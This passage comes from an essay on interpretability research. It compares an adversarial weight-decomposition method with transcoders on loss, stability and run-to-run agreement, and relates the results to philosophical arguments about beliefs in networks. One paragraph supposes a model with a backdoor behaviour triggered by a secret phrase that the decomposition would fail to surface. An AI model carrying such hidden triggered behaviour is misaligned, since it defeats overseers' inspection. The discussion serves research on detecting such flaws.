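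They replaced all four MLPs at once. Each transcoder could receive either the stream vector from the original model or one that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The increases in loss were:

| Method | Tested on original vectors | Tested on vectors with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original vectors | 0.18 at best | About 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on vectors with errors | About 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
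| Adversarial decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders therefore beat the decomposition under the conditions they were trained for and failed badly under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to make up for particular errors instead of imitating the MLPs. This seems right, because a faithful imitation of an MLP should work with either kind of input.

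The decomposition's stability is less decisive evidence because random and adversarial masks exposed it to many kinds of partial deletion during training, while each transcoder was trained on only one kind of input. A fairer test would train transcoders on a mixture of the two kinds of input. The decomposition would still have an advantage, because its parts use the model's own nonlinear functions and, with the remainder, add up to the model's weights.

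### Does the method really read the weights?

The subcomponents are fixed, but the network that scores them takes activations as input, specifically the vectors entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text. The input includes later positions because a subcomponent at one token may affect predictions several tokens on. The scoring network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it describes. This is a serious obstacle to decomposing large models, though a smaller scoring network might work.

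The scoring network might also work out the answer itself and keep only the subcomponents that produce it, a concern similar to the one about using a powerful probe on Othello-GPT. The adversarial test limits this risk because, if the answer depended on leaving out certain subcomponents, the search could restore them and the divergence would rise. But the test can only detect harmful masks that the search finds, and longer searches still found more.

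The choice of texts affects both the parts and their scores. Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers, and the phrase never occurs in the texts used for the decomposition. The model doesn't need the weights responsible for that behaviour on any of those texts, so nothing in the decomposition's training favours gathering them into one component. They would still be somewhere in the sum, perhaps in the remainder or scattered over unused subcomponents, but a researcher who read only the labelled parts would miss them.

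### Do models have parts of this kind?

If a model has one true set of parts, repeated decompositions should find the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method from different random starting points and matched each rank-one subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The runs found related subcomponents, but mostly not the same ones. Transcoders trained in the usual way, on one MLP at a time, agreed much better, at 0.81, but transcoders trained on the final output did not.

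Some disagreement between runs is unavoidable when a component has a rank above one, because two runs could find the same component and divide it differently. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of one rank-one matrix that keeps the direction (1, 0) and another that keeps (0, 1), and any other pair of perpendicular directions would work equally well. Grouping subcomponents that the model uses together should remove this kind of difference, but it raised the similarity only to 0.32. The researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully, so better groups might agree more.

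They also think a network may have many equally good decompositions. An instrumentalist could accept this and choose whichever one gives the most useful explanations and edits. A realist would find it harder to accept, and would have to say either that one decomposition is correct for reasons the tests don't detect, or that the parts are only a way of describing the weights.

Even so, the method weakens Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that Network A can't have separate beliefs because its weights are shared. Components can share weights and still be separable. In the first example, (3, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both include the third weight, yet we can delete either and keep the other to see which one an answer depends on. Only an experiment could show whether Network A could be divided this way.

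A component also doesn't have to match a belief. Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in the network's algorithm rather than representations of properties of the input. The subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues studied in detail fit this description, since they direct attention, carry information about gender or complete punctuation.
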